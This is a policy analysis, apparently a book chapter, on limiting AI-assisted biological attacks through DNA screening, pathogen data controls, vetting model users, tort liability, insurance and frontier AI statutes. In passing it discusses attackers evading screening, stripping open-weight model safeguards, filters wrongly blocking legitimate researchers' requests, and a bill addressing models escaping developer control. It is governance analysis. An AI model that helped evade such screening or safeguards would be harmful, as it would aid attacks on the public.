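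*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The funder wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers would let an order through.

The secrecy matters a great deal. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen, that those suppliers catch 90% of dangerous orders, and that an attacker picks a supplier at random. The chance that the order is refused is 72%. If refusals go unreported and the attacker can try three suppliers, the chance that all three refuse is about 37%. If the attacker knows which suppliers don't screen, the chance of being stopped falls to zero. A report to the police after the first refusal may therefore achieve more than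 the refusal itself. The new American policy requires verified screening programs to send flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.

Checking is fairly cheap, partly because free screening software is available. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that estimated the security benefit at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. Any such estimate depends on a guess about how likely an attack is, so it is much weaker evidence than the cost of the software.

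### Could governments control the data instead?

Another possible precursor is the data that would teach a biological AI model to design a more dangerous virus. The duty would fall on the laboratories that produce such data and the operators of the databases that store it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, each with stricter controls than the one below.

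| Level | What the data could teach an AI model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in virus families that could cause pandemics among animals |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in virus families likely to infect people |
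| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than the known natural forms |

Level 0 data would stay open to everyone. At higher levels, a database could log who downloads what, limit how much each person takes and flag unusual behaviour, such as a surge of downloads shortly before someone leaves a job. The most sensitive data would stay in a *trusted research environment*, a secure computing system where approved scientists can run their programs on the data but can't remove it. If they trained a model on the most hazardous data, they couldn't remove its weights either. Health researchers already use systems like this for patient records, though not for training very large models.

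Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving the missing viruses. But some of the researchers behind the proposal then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and its predictions about such viruses improved. This supports the idea that the data matters, but it also shows that leaving data out of an open-weight model gives no protection if the same data is available elsewhere.

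The proposal concentrates on data that scientists have not yet produced or published, because nobody can recall the viral sequences already in public databases. Some existing models predict how fit a virus will be from its sequence alone, without the experimental results that the higher levels are meant to protect. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels would need revision if large amounts of ordinary sequence data turned out to be enough.

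The data restrictions would burden a small group of scientists, but their work matters in an epidemic. The proposal would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak, so that researchers could share results quickly. It would be sensible to settle in advance who makes that decision, since a week's delay at the start of an epidemic can do serious harm.

### Checking who uses the model

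The developer of a hosted model can treat the model's most advanced biology help as the controlled item. A dangerous question from someone who hasn't passed a customer check then triggers the control.

OpenAI and Anthropic both work roughly this way. In its August 2025 safety report for GPT-5, OpenAI described a filter with two steps. A fast program picks out conversations about biology, then a second model checks whether an answer is too dangerous to show. OpenAI also announced a programme that gives vetted life science customers a less restricted version. Anthropic similarly has biology filters and vets organisations for Claude Mythos 5.2.

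The burden on legitimate researchers is poorly measured. A developer can count the requests it blocks, but it often can't tell which were legitimate, as with the blocked grant application on the chikungunya virus. After a refusal, a researcher may rephrase the question, switch to another company's model or give up, and the developer may never learn which.

Vetting organisations instead of individuals would reduce the work. If the 1 million people who want advanced help with pathogens belong to 10,000 institutions, the developer needs 10,000 checks, and each institution can vouch for its own staff. DNA suppliers will check many of the same institutions under the new American policy, so AI developers and DNA suppliers could share the results. This approach would disadvantage scientists outside well-known institutions, such as the founder of a two-person company or a virologist at a poor university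 whose paperwork an American firm finds hard to verify.

Vetting users before giving them access to a model fails when a bad actor has a respectable employer, and it does nothing to stop an attacker who can download a model that is nearly as good. Access control also depends on voluntary company policy, much as DNA screening did before 2024, so careful developers may lose customers to less careful ones.

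### Tools from small laboratories

Licensing the sellers of AI models might work for large hosted models, because only a few companies can afford to build them and those companies already know a good deal about their users. It would work much less well for specialised biological models. Universities, start-ups and non-profit institutes build these, and a small academic lab doesn't have the staff to monitor users. The developers also often release the weights and have no continuing contact with the people who download them.

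The models also take much less computing power to train. EvolutionaryScale trained the largest version of ESM3 with about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. A threshold low enough to cover ESM3 would also cover many ordinary chatbots with very little knowledge of viruses. Further training of an existing model can take far less computing power than building one. Regulators would have to supervise hundreds of small sellers, most of whose products help people study enzymes or design medicines.

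Specialised tools may also be less useful to a novice than a chatbot. Evo 2 works with DNA sequences, and the user has to know which sequence to start from, what to ask for and how to test the result. A general-purpose model could increasingly supply some of that knowledge, so the protection that comes from needing expertise may weaken.

A licence might still make sense for the few tools trained on data from the top levels of the Bloomfield proposal. The developer would already have passed a check to get the data, and the trusted research environment could stop the weights from leaving. Everyone else could keep publishing models freely. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly argue that controlling the most dangerous data would reduce worries about releasing models openly.

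### The worked case with a check on DNA

Suppose that 80% of the attackers in the worked case who would otherwise succeed have to order synthetic DNA, and that suppliers screen orders as effectively as in the example above. Suppose also that a filter on the hosted model removes half of the danger the model adds, while users of the open-weight model have removed all its safeguards.

| Expected deaths per year | Hosted model with a filter | Open-weight model |
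|---|---|---|
| No checks on DNA | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Attackers pick a supplier at random, and one refusal ends the attempt | 850 | 1,270 |
| Attackers can try three suppliers | 1,400 | 2,100 |
| Attackers know a supplier that doesn't check | 2,000 | 3,000 |

With good DNA screening, the open-weight model leads to 1,270 expected deaths a year. This is fewer than with the filtered model and no screening, and not far above the 1,000 expected with neither AI nor screening. The attacker still gets all the model's advice, but can't turn it into a virus as easily. Unlike a licence to publish weights, screening can be introduced after the model's release. If the new American policy takes full effect in October 2027, it could still stop an attacker who downloaded a model in 2026.

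The table treats the model and the check as independent, which overstates the check's effectiveness. A model might help an attacker find a careless supplier or a route that needs no DNA order. If the model reduced the share of successful attackers who need to order DNA from 80% to 50%, expected deaths in the best open-weight case would rise from 1,270 to 1,920.

Even perfect screening would miss the other 20%. Some pathogens exist in nature or in laboratory freezers, and Gronvall notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. A state weapons programme can make its own DNA, and a trained virologist may have a benchtop machine and a good reason to order pieces of dangerous viruses. Screening is therefore most effective against novices, who already have little chance of success, and least effective against the trained people whom a model might help most.

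## Can negligence law and AI safety statutes handle rare catastrophes?

Controls on chemicals and synthetic DNA put duties on the sellers of ingredients, but do not specify how carefully a developer should build and run its model. Where no special regime applies, American courts apply negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause carelessly. Its test suits the worked case better than most, because it weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. But no company can pay for a million deaths, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer only a small part of the incentive it ought to have. Statutes in California, New York and the European Union apply before any harm occurs, though the American ones mostly require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it.

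### What the victims' families would have to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The developer must have owed the victims reasonable care, failed to take it, and by that failure caused them a kind of harm that courts compensate. Death clearly qualifies as damage, so the parties would dispute duty, breach and causation.

The usual starting point for breach is *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose in New York harbour in 1944 and sank with its cargo of flour. The man who should have been aboard had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution if the burden of doing so (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). This rule, B < P × L, is called the *Hand formula*.

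American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they judge safety rules, so a million deaths is a loss of $10 trillion. The model adds a 0.2% chance of that loss each year, so its expected harm is $20 billion a year. A safeguard that halves the uplift would prevent $10 billion of that harm. Under the Hand formula, a developer that refuses to spend $2 billion a year on such a safeguard is negligent, even though 99.99999% of its users are harmless. The burden also includes the inconvenience to lawful users such as biologists.

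Duty is less certain, because the attacker does the killing. A company can be negligent for giving someone else a foreseeable opportunity to do harm, but judges limit this liability. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, warns against letting juries decide whether shops have screened their customers well enough, and courts have held that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has a driving licence. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, draws on these examples in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ramakrishnan finds it indefensible to say that AI developers owe no duty regarding misuse, but would let judges dismiss many such claims early. A developer that hosts its own model is in a weaker position than the car dealer, because its system generates every answer the attacker receives.

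Whether the families can prove causation depends on the model's uplift. They must show that the attack would probably have failed without the model. In the worked case, one of every three successful attacks would have succeeded anyway, so the probability that the model made the difference is two in three, which is enough. If a safeguard halved the uplift, the model would only double an attacker's chances, and the probability would be exactly one half, which is not enough. Statistics alone would therefore never make a developer liable for a model that only doubles the danger.

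Courts can be more generous than that. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 appeals court decision that allowed a finding of causation because a careless act had raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened. But the families would also have to link the attack to the specific failing they allege, such as a safety test that the developer skipped. And they would need to know which model the attacker used. If the developer hosted the model, they could find that in its logs. If the attacker downloaded the model, there may be no record, which gives developers another selfish reason to release the weights.

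### Is the model a defective product?

The families could also claim that the model had a *design defect*. Courts often decide such claims by asking whether a reasonable alternative design existed, the test that some scholars wanted for copyright. But no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, according to Ramakrishnan. Product liability also generally requires a commercial sale or distribution, so it might not cover a stolen model or one that a developer gave away.

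The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, has drafted a bill for state legislatures, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would treat a frontier model as a product even if the developer delivers it as a service. Courts judging the model's design would consider how well its safeguards resist trickery and removal by further training. An open-weight developer could not avoid liability by blaming whoever retrained the model if it should have known that the release would make the retraining possible. The bill would also require developers to keep test results and logs for six years, and let courts assume that any missing records would have counted against the developer.

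Ramakrishnan would instead help plaintiffs within negligence law. If a model clearly malfunctions, the family could put its case to a jury without expert evidence of what the developer did wrong. The main examples are chatbots that encourage a suicide or endorse a psychotic user's delusions. Help with a pathogen might qualify if the developer had trained the model to refuse and it answered anyway. If the attacker posed as a vaccine researcher and got an ordinary technical answer, it is hard to call that a malfunction.

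### The loss that the developer never pays

A court can use the Hand formula to decide what the developer should have done, but whether the developer does it depends on how much it expects to pay. Suppose the developer must pay for any catastrophe its model causes but has only $500 billion, 5% of the $10 trillion loss.

| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one catastrophe | $10 trillion | $500 billion |
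| Expected loss per year from the model | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Yearly value of a safeguard that halves the uplift | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |

A safeguard costing $2 billion a year would leave society $8 billion better off but the developer $1.5 billion worse off, so a self-interested developer would not buy it. If a start-up with $1 billion released the same model, its expected liability would be only $2 million a year, and it would pay at most $1 million a year for the safeguard.

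The table assumes *strict liability*, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Negligence encourages precautions somewhat better, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Buying the safeguard could then save the developer the full $1 billion of expected liability instead of half. Ramakrishnan argues more generally that if any catastrophe would bankrupt a company, strict liability gives it no financial reason to prefer a $1 trillion disaster to a $5 trillion one, but under negligence its precautions might save it from bankruptcy. The company's lawyers can use that argument when they ask for safety funding.

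The advantage is small. The developer would now pay up to $1 billion for a safeguard worth $10 billion, and only if it trusts a jury to find that it took reasonable care, even after a million deaths. Ramakrishnan also warns that a company that already expects a ruinous judgment may take more risks to try to earn enough to survive it, since it has nothing left to lose.

### Should frontier AI be treated like dynamite?

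A firm that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the damage even if it followed every precaution. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, the same rule applies to any *abnormally dangerous* activity, meaning one that creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care and that is not in common usage.

Gabriel Weil, one of the law professors who criticised the Illinois liability shield, is the best-known advocate of applying this rule to frontier AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the core problem that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. He adds in a July 2026 paper that courts applying negligence law examine a developer's precautions but overlook the decision to engage in a dangerous activity at all. If a model causes harm in a way that scientists cannot yet predict,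 a plaintiff cannot identify a precaution that the developer should have taken.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take. I think he is right about the law, but Weil's view still has some merit in the worked case.

Suppose the developer buys every safeguard that is worth its cost, and 1,000 expected deaths a year remain. Under negligence it owes nothing for those deaths, so it has little reason to look for a better safeguard. Strict liability would still give it some reason to look.

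The strongest objection is that a developer made to pay for harms may withdraw a beneficial feature because it cannot charge for all the benefits. Suppose a vaccine-design feature saves 300 lives a year, adds 100 expected deaths and earns $200 million. Society gains 200 lives, but a developer that had to pay $1 billion a year for the deaths would withdraw the feature. Weil proposes subsidising the beneficial work. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about any one feature, and that no agency could easily run a scheme detailed enough to do so. The objection is weaker when a developer can preserve the benefit by offering the feature only to vetted laboratories.

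Existing doctrine also creates problems for Weil's position. Courts have generally applied the dynamite rule to people who use dangerous things and refused to extend it to those who sell them. A billion people use the model, which seems like common usage, although only a few companies can build such a model. Ramakrishnan expects the number of companies to grow.

### A bill to impose strict liability

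A legislature could avoid these doctrinal problems by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's second model bill of July 2026, does this for developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations in a training run. They would be strictly liable if a frontier model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths could come from one event or accumulate over 12 months. Companies that only use or resell the model would be exempt from the Act, and developers could not shift the cost to them by contract.

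The first example in the institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is help with a biological weapon. The summary argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when only the developer has access to the evidence. The bill removes that burden, though the families would still have to prove that the model caused the deaths. It also leaves negligence claims intact, so, unlike under the Illinois shield bill, a careless developer could be liable for 99 deaths as well as for 100.

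For open-weight models, the bill covers reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. That limit gives a developer some certainty, but people can keep using copies of the model after the five years. If people used the model in the worked case for 20 years and the danger stayed constant, three quarters of the expected deaths would come after that period.

The bill does not address the developer's inability to pay. It does not require insurance, and it generally caps civil penalties at $5 million per violation. A developer with $500 billion would still value the safeguard at $0.5 billion, less than under negligence alone. Since the bill keeps negligence claims, a careful developer would still face strict liability and lose the reward for taking care that makes negligence useful here.

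### Charging for near misses

Weil recognises the problem of insolvency. His essay in Noema also uses the figure of one million deaths, and he concludes that a company facing such a loss has no further financial reason to care how much worse it could be. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that the company can afford. If an accident reveals a weakness that could have caused a catastrophe, the company would pay for part of that catastrophe in advance.

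In the worked case, the developer's expected liability falls $19 billion a year short of the expected harm. If a smaller accident from the same weakness led to a lawsuit once a year, each award would need to include $19 billion in punitive damages. If such a lawsuit came once every ten years, each award would need to include $190 billion. If they came less often than about once every 26 years, the required award would exceed the developer's $500 billion and the method would fail.

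Courts could not easily make such awards under present law. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and a $19 billion award for an accident that hurt a few people would far exceed that ratio. Weil also accepts in a post for LawAI that liability works poorly for dangers that give no warning. Nearly all of the 100 yearly attempts in the worked case fail, and most would presumably fail in private without hurting anyone, so nobody would sue.

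Liability could also reward the wrong precautions. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes that companies might work to eliminate small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. For instance, a filter that stops unskilled amateurs could prevent most near misses without stopping a trained virologist. The paper proposes basing damages on how much precautions against the small accident would also reduce the large risk, which would be hard for a jury to judge.

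### What insurance could add

According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil's framework also includes compulsory insurance, with requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance turns a remote loss into an annual premium and gives the insurer a reason to inspect safeguards before setting the price.

Compulsory insurance would improve the developer's incentives only if it covered more than the developer could already lose. Suppose a law required $1.5 trillion of cover on top of the developer's own $500 billion. If the premium equalled the expected payout, it would be $3 billion a year. A safeguard that halved the uplift would save $1.5 billion in premiums and $0.5 billion in the developer's own expected losses, so the developer would pay up to $2 billion for it. That is still only a fifth of the safeguard's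 value to society. Insurers also offer far less than $1.5 trillion of cover. American nuclear operators, who must carry insurance and contribute to a common pool, have about $16 billion available for one accident.

For the start-up with $1 billion, a much smaller policy of $16 billion would multiply the value it places on the safeguard by 17. Compulsory insurance may therefore be most useful as an entry requirement for companies with little to lose. The insurer would have no record of past catastrophes to base its price on, so it would need the same evidence about uplift that regulators lack.

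### When regulation works better than liability

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four conditions that help decide between liability and regulation. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, because they can choose the cheapest precautions themselves. It also tends to cost less to run, since courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise everyone all the time. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they cause, or when they might escape a lawsuit.

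Developers of frontier models know much more about them than governments do, which favours liability. But the cost of supervision is a weak objection to regulation, because there are few developers and $20 billion of expected harm a year would justify a large inspectorate. Developers' inability to pay is a very strong reason for regulation, since it removes 95% of their incentive to take care even before any dispute about evidence. The chance of escaping a lawsuit also favours regulation, especially for open weights. Shavell thought the best answer was often to use both liability and regulation, and the worked case seems a clear example.

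Ramakrishnan defends negligence but comes close to this position. In 2024 he thought detailed regulation might be premature, but he now considers advance regulation urgent, partly because lawsuits discourage developers from investigating dangers that only they are equipped to find. A test result that shows a serious risk can help a plaintiff prove causation and win punitive damages. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to hire independent investigators, or make its directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Directors could not pay $10 trillion either, but they would risk their own money.

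### Three statutes written for this risk

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act regulate the developers of powerful models before anyone has misused them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the European duties depend on a model's computing power and capabilities, whatever its intended use.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
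| **Trigger** | More than 10^26 training operations; the main duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| **Harm in view** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The same after amendment; at least 100 deaths or serious injuries in the first version | No fixed number; large-scale effects on health, safety or society |
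| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
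| **Timing** | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The computing thresholds, like the quantity thresholds for chemicals, are easy to check, but they are as crude a measure of biological danger as the threshold in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. The incident reports resemble the reports European chemical sellers must make about suspicious sales, except that developers report their own failures rather than their customers.

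California's law expressly covers expert-level help with biological weapons. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form, so the law could miss much of the uplift that novices get, as export law could.

Both American statutes mainly require developers to publish a framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this approach, which also appears in Illinois's SB 315. The frameworks resemble the declarations that chemical plants make under the weapons treaty, but there are no inspectors to check them. Illinois does add yearly audits. The developer largely chooses its own standard. In the worked case, it could comply with California's law without buying the safeguard if it described the 0.2% risk honestly and explained why it accepts that risk. A $1 million penalty is tiny compared with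 the $2 billion price of the safeguard, but the families could later use the framework as evidence of what the developer knew. The statute may therefore have more effect through negligence law than through its own fines.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter rule, which would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The rule would have applied the negligence standard before release, but later amendments removed it.

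The European duty to reduce risks is closer to that abandoned rule. It also resembles a catch-all control, because it covers unlisted dangers. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is more than its expected liability in the worked case. The European Commission could impose that fine before anyone had died. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commerce Department used the same kind of power in June 2026, but the Commission's power rests on a statute written for the purpose. The systemic-risk duties apply to open-weight models too, though a recall would not reach copies that people have already saved.

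### What Congress has considered

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. The audits would be the closest equivalent in American AI law to the chemical treaty's inspections. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

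In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

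Anthropic's bill seems to be a reaction to the June export order, when one official restricted two of the company's models without a hearing. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it overcorrects. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Both bills would override state laws like California's, and Anthropic's would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

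A court hearing protects developers and users from arbitrary decisions, and a judge can demand evidence that the public never saw in June. The difficulty is the word "imminent", which recalls the standard for stopping a publication in the encryption cases. The model in the worked case adds 2,000 expected deaths a year, far above the bill's threshold of 50, but it causes an extra catastrophe only about once every 500 years, so the department could show that the danger was foreseeable and enormous and still lose. It would have a better chance if it discovered a particular attack in progress, but then closing one account might be enough to stop the attack. With an open-weight model, the department would have to win before the release, when no attacker had yet used the model and imminence would be hardest to prove.
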